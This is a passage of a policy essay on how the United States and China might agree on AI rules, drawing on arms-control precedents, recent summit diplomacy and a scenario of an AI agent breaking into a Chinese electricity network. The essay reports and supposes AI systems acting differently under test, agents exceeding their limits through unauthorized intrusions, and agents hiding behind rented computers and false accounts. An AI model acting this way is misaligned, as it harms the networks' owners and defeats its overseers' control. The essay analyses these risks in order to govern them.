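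Warheads raise a harder problem, since a detailed image would reveal the design. Princeton University notes that inspectors have instead counted delivery systems such as submarines and missile silos, without checking that anyone dismantled the warheads. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2012), in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, proposed comparing each warhead with a reference item without revealing either. Their method works roughly as follows:

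1. The host secretly loads two sets of neutron detectors with the "negative" of the reference item's image, meaning high counts where the object blocks neutrons and low counts where it lets them through.
2. The inspector chooses at random which set to place behind the reference item and which behind the item under test.
3. A beam of neutrons passes through each item and adds a "positive" image to the detectors.
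4. If the item matches, the positive and the negative add up to the same count everywhere, and the inspector sees a blank picture. If it doesn't match, a pattern appears.

A host trying to pass off a fake would have to load one set with the fake's negative and hope that the inspector placed it behind the fake. The host has a 50% chance of succeeding each time, and Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 95% after five rounds. *A zero knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* explains that the inspector never measures the secret, so nobody has to hide it.

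No arms control agreement uses the method yet, and Glaser has questioned whether real equipment would be sensitive enough. The method also proves only that two items match, so someone first has to establish that the reference item is a real warhead. The hash of an AI model has the same limitation.

### Chemical weapons, biological weapons and battleships

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapon but did not provide for inspections. The United States had given up its offensive program in 1969, partly because biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own program. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Defectors began describing the program in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it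 in 1992.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, by contrast, requires members to declare their stocks and factories. A permanent organization in The Hague sends inspectors to watch the destruction of the weapons and visit commercial chemical plants. By July 2023, when the United States finished destroying its arsenal, inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile. Syria joined in 2013 but went on using chemical weapons, and investigators from the organization later attributed several attacks to its air force. Inspections made Syria's denials much less credible, but they did not stop it from cheating.

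Inspections explain only part of the difference. Chemical arsenals consisted of thousands of tons of material in guarded depots, and many generals thought them clumsy weapons. A dangerous bacterium fits in a vial, multiplies, and can be grown with much the same equipment used to make a vaccine. Even if the biological convention had provided for inspectors, they would have had a harder job.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let Britain and the United States each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. All five wanted to avoid the cost of another naval race. The treaty provided for no inspections, but a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide, so the powers could count each other's ships. They scrapped ships and largely stopped building battleships. Competition moved to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but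 not in number. Japanese nationalists resented their country's smaller share, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave.

*AI Dialogue with China*, an opinion piece from the R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, uses the naval and biological treaties to argue that Washington should talk to Beijing about AI but not sign any agreement. It says that Japan left the naval treaties and built freely after the other parties had planned their fleets around the limits, and that the Soviet Union cheated while still a party to the biological treaty. The biological case supports the argument well, since compliance with many AI rules would be just as hard to verify. The naval case supports it less, because Japan left openly after about a decade of restraint, and the notice period gave the others a warning. The piece does not discuss the Chemical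 Weapons Convention, the obvious counterexample.

The naval treaty had two weaknesses. One member would accept its fixed ratio only while that member was weaker, and the competition moved to whatever the treaty did not limit. If an AI agreement covered only false answers to inspectors, a government seeking an advantage would look for it in systems that inspectors never question.

### Technologies that rivals already share

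Enemies follow many of the same civilian rules every day. Under the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, two ships meeting head-on both turn to starboard. Rule 1, in a copy published by the marine surveyors' institute IIMS, applies the rules to "all vessels upon the high seas", though governments may make special rules on extra signal lights for warships. A captain who turned the wrong way would endanger their own ship, and the other crew would see it. Because this is a pure coordination problem, the rule needs hardly any enforcement.

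Rules that help both sides avoid an accident do little when one side is threatening to cause one. In 2011 the head of the US Navy said that the United States needed no incidents agreement with China because it already had the collision rules. But the cargo ships that blocked an American vessel in 2009 gained by breaking those rules.

The Red Cross emblem protects medical staff, hospitals and ambulances in war. Armies must not attack anyone who displays it properly, and must not use it to disguise soldiers. Both sides get the same protection, and each wants it for its own wounded. The emblem must be visible to work, so the enemy can often see a breach. But an army can gain a lot from a single deception. In 2008, a member of a Colombian military team wore the emblem during an operation that tricked guerrillas into handing over 15 hostages, and the president later apologized. Each such misuse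 makes real ambulances less safe. Armies have also attacked many marked hospitals.

The red cross emblem was less neutral than its founders believed. The Ottoman Empire adopted a red crescent in the 1870s because the cross offended its Muslim soldiers, and in 2005 governments added a red crystal with no religious meaning. Drafters of an AI rule might first ask the other side whether it also considers their wording neutral.

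Telecommunication standards are a closer precedent for AI because they govern machines. Twenty European states founded the International Telegraph Union in 1865. Before such agreements, clerks at some borders had to write out each telegram and hand it across. The United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the union's successor, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), throughout the Cold War. The ITU's constitution lets members stop private telegrams that they consider dangerous to state security, so members could agree on technical standards without agreeing on what people may say. For much the same reason, rivals can agree that an AI should be honest about its own actions while disagreeing about political content.

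Internet standards work in a similar way. Engineers from American and Chinese companies help write them, anyone can read them, and a device that ignores one usually fails to connect. But a successful connection does not prove a standard is safe. In 2006 the American standards agency NIST published a random number generator that the National Security Agency had promoted. The next year, researchers showed that whoever chose certain numbers in it could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014, after leaked documents had strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had kept such a key.

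The Swiss company Crypto AG is a warning about neutral suppliers. It sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, many of which trusted it partly because it was Swiss. In 2020 American, German and Swiss journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970. They had weakened many of the machines so that they could read customers' messages. The Germans sold their share in the 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. Customers could check that one machine could decrypt another's messages, but not whether anyone else could read them.

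The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines because they suspected the company's Western links. The victims were mostly countries that could not build their own machines. Beijing and Washington would probably be just as suspicious of a neutral country that supplied the equipment for AI inspections, so each would want its own computers in the sealed room. Smaller countries would have more trouble protecting themselves.

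### Which features went with success

| Precedent | Could a rival see a breach? | Gain from cheating alone | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at sea | Yes, its own crews were there | Small | Fewer incidents, and reviews continued through crises |
| Permissive action links | No | None | The Soviet Union built its own locks |
| Threshold Test Ban | Yes, but with large errors | Small | Tests stayed near or below the limit, amid false accusations |
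| Open Skies | Yes, as a refused flight | Small | More than 1,500 flights, then both main members left |
| Chemical weapons | Usually | Small for most members | Declared stockpiles destroyed, some use continued |
| Biological weapons | No | Large, in Soviet eyes | A secret program for two decades |
| Battleships | Yes | Large, once Japan wanted to expand | About a decade of restraint |
| Collision rules | Yes | Usually none | Almost universal use |
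| Red Cross emblem | Usually | Occasionally large | Wide respect, with serious abuses |
| Telecommunication standards | Yes, unless someone hid a flaw | None from ignoring the standard | Almost universal use |

How much a country can gain by cheating seems to matter most to whether a rule works. With the nuclear locks, a rule could work even though nobody could check it, because there was almost nothing to gain by cheating. The treaty on biological weapons, where the gain was large and breaches were invisible, failed. In cases between these two, it helped that the victim could see the breach and had somewhere to complain. The naval officers' annual meeting outlasted several crises partly because it dealt with specific incidents at sea and left political disputes such as Afghanistan to diplomats.

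Equal rules also helped, but they were not always enough. Open Skies gave Russia and the United States the same quota, but Russia still expected its rival's allies to share what they saw with the United States. Open Skies also shows that visible breaches and working technology cannot preserve an agreement its members no longer value. The United States had satellites, so it could leave without losing much.

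Ten well-known cases are weak evidence for a general rule. Wagner's caution about harmony also applies, because some of the successes may only show where agreement was easy. The GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all began with narrow, practical steps to reduce risk. The naval agreement fits that pattern, but the article is an opinion piece and does not examine narrow steps that led to nothing further.

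### Where AI breaks the analogy

*AI is easy to copy.* A developer can delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a few drives, whereas a scrapped battleship is gone. Agreements that depended on counting or destroying objects are therefore the weakest precedents. The R Street Institute is right that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, at least for limiting how models behave, although governments can count the chips that run them. The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer but less comfortable precedent, because a hidden sample of bacteria can also replace a destroyed stockpile.

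*AI changes within months.* The Threshold Test Ban waited 16 years for ratification, and Open Skies took almost ten years to enter into force. An AI agreement that took as long would describe systems that nobody used any more. The formal talks on incidents at sea were faster. They began in October 1971 and produced a signed text in under eight months. Governments can also act quickly after an accident. They adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The incidents-at-sea text covered distances, signals and maneuvers instead of classes of ship, so it did not become obsolete when the navies replaced their fleets. Similarly, rules about an AI's conduct should age better than rules about its size or design, as long as the tests are updated for new systems.

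*Most advanced AI is private.* Admirals could promise how their captains would behave because they commanded them. The US government does not command Anthropic or OpenAI in that way, and the Chinese government has tighter but still incomplete control over its companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that private ownership need not prevent an agreement from working. It requires members to pass laws that bind their own citizens and companies, and commercial plants accept international inspectors. Open-weight models would be harder to inspect because anyone can run them, while chemical plants have fixed addresses.

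*AI may behave differently when it is tested.* A nerve agent stays the same whether or not an inspector is watching, but an AI system's behavior can change, and so can its software. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, warns that someone could alter a weapon's code after inspectors had approved it. Car regulation provides a closer precedent than arms control. Volkswagen fitted millions of diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions while they ran. Researchers exposed this by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. The equivalent for AI would be to observe systems in ordinary use, which rivals will rarely allow.

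The naval agreement avoided this problem because it governed only what ships did near the other side's ships, so a captain who behaved well whenever the rival was watching was fully complying. Some rules for AI are similar, such as bans on a country's agents breaking into its rival's hospitals or posing as the rival's citizens. The victim experiences the breach directly, so no staged test is necessary. A rival can't directly observe whether an AI is honest with its own overseers, but each government wants that honesty anyway, as it did with the nuclear locks. A rule against secretly helping with a coup has neither advantage until the coup begins.

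A complaint channel works only if the victim knows which country to complain to. Both navies knew whose ship had come too close, because warships fly flags and carry numbers. An AI agent can act through rented computers and false accounts, as some did in the summer of 2026, so a victim that sees the attack may still not know which country the agent came from or whether anyone ordered it. Protected logs could settle both questions for agents on declared machines. For any other agent, a government might have a channel as good as the navies' and still be unable to tell whether it was complaining to the right country.

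## Choosing the form of agreement and answering breaches

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The only rule on the use of AI that both had put in writing was two years old and covered nuclear weapons. Several other forms of agreement fall between talks and a treaty. More formal agreements can support rules that a government would be tempted to break, but they take longer to negotiate and require each side to reveal more.

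### Five forms of agreement

| Form | What the governments do | Behaviors it suits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel national rules | Each regulates its own developers, whatever the other does | Honesty to overseers; staying within limits; refusal of biological weapons help; no hidden loyalties at home | Any promise to the rival |
| Joint declaration | Both publish the same statement | A human decision over nuclear weapons | What counts as a breach |
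| Incident channel | Each warns the other and answers questions about particular events | Staying within limits, when an agent crosses a border | Anything that nobody has noticed |
| Reciprocal testing | Each runs agreed tests on some of the other's systems | Truthful answers to inspectors; openness to inspection; refusals by commercial models | Systems that neither side lists |
| Treaty with verification | Both accept legal duties, regular checks and penalties | No hidden loyalties in exports; limits on publishing dangerous weights | Most secret use by the state |

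Lighter forms of agreement suit behaviors that each government wants regardless of what its rival does. A government that already wants truthful AI, for example, would gain little from a treaty on it. Testing is worthwhile when one side needs to know about the other's systems, and binding duties are worthwhile when each side could gain by cheating.

No form of agreement is well suited to requiring AI systems to refuse to help overthrow a foreign government. States would be tempted enough to cheat that a treaty seems called for, but inspectors would miss most breaches. A treaty would make a breach more embarrassing if it were exposed, but wouldn't increase the chance of exposure. Until verification improves, a joint declaration with a short list of forbidden acts might achieve almost as much as a treaty.

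Domestic politics also affects the choice. The US Senate has to approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote. A president can usually make a political commitment alone, but the next president can drop it just as easily.

Governments can combine these forms and adopt them in any order. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed one sequence to the UN Security Council in September 2026, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Under his proposal, governments would start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then create a global alert system. The United States and China have started with the last step, the alerts.

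### The record from Bletchley to Shenzhen

In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union issued a nonbinding declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

In April 2024, the Chinese and US foreign ministers announced their governments' first dialogue on AI, according to VOV World's *China, US reach five-point consensus following Wang-Blinken meeting*. The dialogue took place in Geneva that May, and MacCarthy and Schonander say the mismatched delegations let it veer into politics and trade.

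Biden and Xi achieved more in Lima that November, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to a White House statement quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. China's official summary included the same point. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said neither country had been about to give AI control of its weapons. Bloomberg's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes him calling the principle "a good place to start". MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the governments negotiated only when and how to announce a policy each already favored.

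MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of talks to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. The company did not release the model to the public, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. After Trump visited Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep such models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the governments would hold a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

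The summit's broader language was just as open to interpretation. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Zongyuan Zoe Liu argues in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that the two governments define this phrase differently. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai noted reports that trade negotiators were now coordinating the AI talks, and predicted that export controls would become a central subject.

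In September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as their first dialogue on AI. Trump then posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and called for AI to remain under human control. By the end of Xi's visit, the governments had announced a continuing dialogue and an incident channel.

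The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. China's Xinhua does not mention military decisions in its English account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), or in its Chinese one.

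| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A protocol to keep models from non-state actors (Bessent) | A dialogue between governments on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" |
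| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans are involved in military decisions (Bessent) | The countries should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control |

Bessent's wording was inconsistent. He first said humans should be involved in "any" military decision the technology makes, then that it should not act autonomously in "major" military actions. A ship that automatically shot down incoming missiles might break the first version but not the second. If one government accused the other of breaking the understanding, it would have no agreed text to cite.

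The governments have chances to write an agreement. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, and the presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### "Super intelligence" and AI

The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI, and means the channel for "SI incidents" to cover today's systems too. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for systems far beyond human ability, so a reader could easily assume that the channel covers only machines that don't exist yet.

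The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese government's English text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, uses "AI" throughout. In Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump proposes cooperation on *chaoji zhineng* (super intelligence) and Xi warns about the risks of *rengong zhineng* (artificial intelligence).

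A joint text could use both names if it also defined which systems it covered. Without a definition, a government could avoid reporting an embarrassing incident by claiming the agent involved was not intelligent enough to count.

### Company auditors as a basis for reciprocal checks

Governments will find it easier to exchange test results if someone in each country is already checking its AI companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 3, 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The companies made the underlying promises in a voluntary accord they signed with Trump in September.

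*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes a different system in China, with mandatory registration and testing of models, backed by technical standards that experts from companies, universities and government write together.

American auditors and Chinese testing bodies could each complete the same short form for every major model, listing the version examined, the tests run, the number of failures and what the company did about them. They could first fill it in for the same public model to check that both used it in the same way. The governments could then exchange forms for commercial models and, later, allow each other to repeat a few of the tests.

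American auditors would at first be a weak basis for an agreement. An audit of internal controls may establish that a company has a procedure for investigating failures without measuring how often its models fail. A company that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one. The accord also covers six companies but not the agencies that use their models, and Beijing worries more about those agencies.

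### Talking, signing and bargaining

Sheehan, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks binding agreements with real force are probably out of reach for now. He recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks from its own AI for the sake of its own security. Meetings help both countries learn better methods and see what the other is doing. Without that information, leaders will assume that their rival has abandoned safety. Chinese officials can't prove that they will act on a risk just by saying so, but an expert from the other country who talks with them can usually tell whether they have thought seriously about it.

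Some shared methods would also make the rival's AI more capable. Sheehan would accept that if the safety gain were large enough compared with the capability gain, and gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

Sheehan, MacCarthy and Schonander all oppose bargaining over safety. Sheehan would rather American officials walk away if Beijing offered more safety work in return for American chips, because he expects Beijing would do the work half-heartedly. MacCarthy and Schonander also want to keep open-weight policy and Chinese access to American models out of the talks. They consider even the more modest alternatives too ambitious for the next phase. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to lead to some constraints on both countries' AI. The analyst Paul Triolo suggests a crisis mechanism with red lines on subjects such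 as cyber operations and model theft.

The main weakness of parallel action is that it can't produce behaviors that each side wants only if the other accepts them too. Country A will not give up an AI that could help depose country B's leaders just because the two countries' experts had a useful conversation. Sheehan acknowledges that the approach may not be enough. The objection to bargaining is also weaker for some promises than for others. Safety research done reluctantly is probably worthless, but a reluctant government can still keep a promise to report incidents.

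The R Street Institute welcomes talks but fears they will lead to binding limits, which would hold back whichever country honored them. It also worries that finance officials, who lead the American side, will produce commitments and metrics that make a summit look successful. It would be satisfied with crisis channels, a list of shared concerns and progress toward a consensus on military AI. It cites the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow as a success that did not limit either country's weapons.

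This is a good argument against an unverifiable cap on capabilities, and against an unverified promise not to use AI against a rival's leaders. It is a much weaker argument against rules that a country can follow with little disadvantage. The United States is no weaker for having its agents stay out of hospital networks and report truthfully to their operators, even if China's agents do neither. Even a crisis channel needs some agreed terms, since officials have to know which events to report.

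The other extreme includes Plan A, the shared monitoring scheme in *AI 2040*, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement to limit AI training. Supporters of such plans fear that AI could escape human control or give one country lasting dominance. Exchanging testing methods would prevent neither if both countries kept racing.

One criticism of Plan A is that it doesn't specify how decisions would be made. Suppose inspectors report that a new American model passed 48 of 50 safety tests, and someone has to decide whether its developer may continue. If both governments must approve, Beijing could block the model to help its own companies. If Washington can proceed alone, Beijing would learn about the failures but couldn't stop the developer. One possible reply is that an agreement can set the pass mark in advance, along with a default response to failures, such as a 60-day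 pause while a joint panel examines them. That would narrow the dispute, although a government could still manipulate the choice of tests.

Friedman's criticism that Plan A ignores relative power is harder to answer, because better drafting can't make Washington willing to give up its lead. The best reply is that what governments will accept can change quickly after a disaster, as it did after Chernobyl. If an AI accident had a similar effect, governments with a finished draft could act sooner, and perhaps more wisely, than those starting from nothing. This is a good reason to write detailed treaties now, but not a reason to delay lighter forms of agreement until a treaty is possible.

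### An agent in the other side's network

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent enters the network of an electricity company in China. It copies passwords and installs a program, but the power stays on. Chinese engineers find the program. The same steps would apply if a Chinese agent had entered an American network.

The incident channel exists to give notice of events like this, but Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. GCSP suggests defining incidents to include the theft of model weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failures of biological safeguards and behavior outside intended limits.

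Parts of that definition are too broad for a channel between rivals, and others are too narrow. A coding agent that edits the wrong file has exceeded its limits, but Beijing does not need to know about it. The agent's presence in the electricity network might not count as a harmful cyberattack, because nothing had broken yet. A better trigger would be any unauthorized access by an AI agent to a system in the other country.

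GCSP also proposes that companies report critical incidents within about 72 hours, the period set by New York's RAISE Act. Companies would presumably report to their own government, so if Washington then took another 72 hours to tell Beijing, the electricity company could wait six days for a warning. The convention on nuclear accidents requires governments to give notice immediately, and the World Health Organization's rules give them 24 hours to report a health emergency after assessing it.

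Notice could therefore come in two parts. Within 24 hours of discovering the intrusion, the American side would name the affected network, confirm whether the agent had stopped and provide a contact. A fuller report would follow within 72 hours. Both deadlines run from discovery, so a company that didn't look for intrusions could miss one without breaching either deadline. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of Claude's break-ins. The agreement would need a separate duty to monitor agents that can reach the internet.

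Prompt notice is also evidence that a breach was an accident rather than government policy, as a calculation with illustrative numbers shows. Suppose Beijing initially sees a 30% chance that Washington ordered the intrusion. It expects an innocent American government to give notice within a day only 60% of the time, because companies can be slow, and a guilty one to do so 10% of the time.

- If notice arrives, the suspicion falls to (0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 7%.
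- If no notice arrives, it rises to (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 49%.

A guilty government could learn to send notices to hide its involvement. If it did so half the time, a notice would reduce Beijing's suspicion only to about 26%. Investigators therefore need evidence that is harder to fake, such as logs that the company committed to before the intrusion.

They should also consider more than two explanations. The company may have mistakenly told the agent that the network was a simulation. The agent may have ignored a clear limit. A criminal may have hijacked it, an employee may have misused it, or an intelligence agency may have given the order. A government is plainly responsible for its own agency's orders. In the other cases, its responsibility depends more on whether it supervised the company properly and acted once it knew.

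*Evidence.* Each side has information that the other needs, and both would have to preserve it from the first notice onward.

| From the owner of the agent | From the victim |
|---|---|
| The agent's instructions and permissions | When the intrusion began and ended |
| The version of the model and its settings | The internet addresses it came from |
| Every computer in the victim's country that it contacted | A copy of the program it installed |
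| The time and method of stopping it | The files and passwords it reached |

Neither list includes model weights or other customers' data. The most sensitive item may be the software flaw the agent used to get in. The electricity company needs to know about it, but Chinese intelligence could use the same flaw against American networks. The two governments could tell the software's maker first and wait for a patch before sharing the details, unless the victim is still in danger.

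An intelligence agency that ordered the intrusion would probably refuse to hand over records, citing secrecy. An innocent agency might also refuse, to protect an unrelated operation. The agreement should treat refusal as a reason for closer checks, not as proof of guilt.

*Graduated response.* A response should depend on what the evidence shows and on how the owner behaved after the discovery.

| Finding | Response |
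|---|---|
| An accident, with prompt notice | Cleanup, compensation and a retest of the agent |
| An accident, with late or incomplete notice | The same, plus extra checks on the company for a year |
| Another accident of the same kind | The company takes its agents offline until they pass new tests |
| No clear explanation | Extra checks, and a stronger response if it happens again |
| An order from the government | Suspension of some benefits of the agreement for a fixed period |

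Governments should suspend only benefits that the offender values, such as inspection visits, shared test results or a related trade concession. China would harm itself if it responded to the intrusion by letting its own AI lie to Chinese officials or help people make biological weapons.

Temporary penalties keep one mistake from ending the agreement, but they also deter less. In the earlier model of cheating, a detected breach ended cooperation forever. If it ends cooperation for only *k* periods, the detection chance needed to make compliance pay rises to

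d ≥ (1 − δ) / (δ(1 − δᵏ)).

| Length of the penalty | Detection needed at δ = 0.9 | Detection needed at δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 11% | 67% |
| Five periods | 27% | 72% |
| Three periods | 41% | 85% |
| One period | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |

Short penalties suit accidental breaches because governments don't choose to commit them, but breaches that a government orders require longer penalties. The difference between short and long penalties is smaller for impatient governments because they care little about distant periods.

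China could also respond outside the agreement, for example with sanctions or a cyberattack of its own. Drafters could ask victims not to retaliate during the first 72 hours if the agent has stopped and its owner is cooperating. A government is unlikely to wait while an attack on its power grid continues.

To repair the breach, the American company would help remove the program, pay for the damage and explain what it had changed to prevent a repeat. It would then retest the agent on new cases, because an agent trained only on this incident might avoid electricity companies but still break into a water company. The settlement should also set a date for restoring any suspended benefits.

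An agreement needs to give each side a legal way to withdraw, preferably with notice to the other. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice, which would be far too long when a six-month lead causes alarm. Ninety days might be more realistic, with a shorter period after a proven government attack. Each side should still have to protect the other's secrets after a withdrawal.

The incident channel should be a separate agreement so that it survives if the rest collapses. The two governments would need it even more after abandoning their rules on AI.

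### Other countries and open-weight developers

The agent in the example could instead have entered a network in a third country. In June 2026, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal. An agent can also run on rented computers in a country that neither developed it nor ordered the attack. That country may hold the only logs, so it needs access to the channel.

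Existing groups are divided between the rivals. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes started without China, and G7 members have discussed a US-led coalition. Liu warns that other countries may see stability between Washington and Beijing as a bargain made without consulting them.

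An incident channel could be open to all of them without anyone deciding which group should lead. Any government that named a contact, preserved evidence and answered requests would receive warnings. Poorer countries would need help investigating incidents, or these duties would be meaningless. At the Security Council, Pakistan warned that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. Giving members free access to the tests and warnings would partly address that concern, but it would not satisfy a government whose main complaint is that it can't buy advanced chips.

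Open-weight models are harder to include because the developer can neither see who is running a copy nor recall it. The duties would have to fall on different people at different times:

- Before publication, the developer tests a copy with its refusals removed.
- After publication, it reports serious faults that it discovers and helps investigators tell whether an agent used its model.
- A cloud company that rents computers to the agent's user preserves the logs and stops the agent when it receives a valid request.
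- The user is responsible for what the agent does.

Drafters also have to decide which developers the rules cover. GCSP suggests starting with models that took at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train and are also well beyond earlier models in capability. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would just reach 10²⁶.

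Many Chinese open-weight models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, one thirtieth of the threshold. A rule based on computing power alone could miss a model that was capable and freely available. A capability test would be fairer to both countries and would make it harder for a developer to stay outside the rule by training more efficiently.

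American pressure on open models would make Beijing suspicious. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that it would also contradict American policy, since the administration's 2025 AI plan encourages such models. They suggest joint research on safeguards that remain in place after a user alters a model. Nobody yet knows how to build such safeguards. Applying the same publication test to American and Chinese developers would reduce the suspicion further, provided both governments helped write it.
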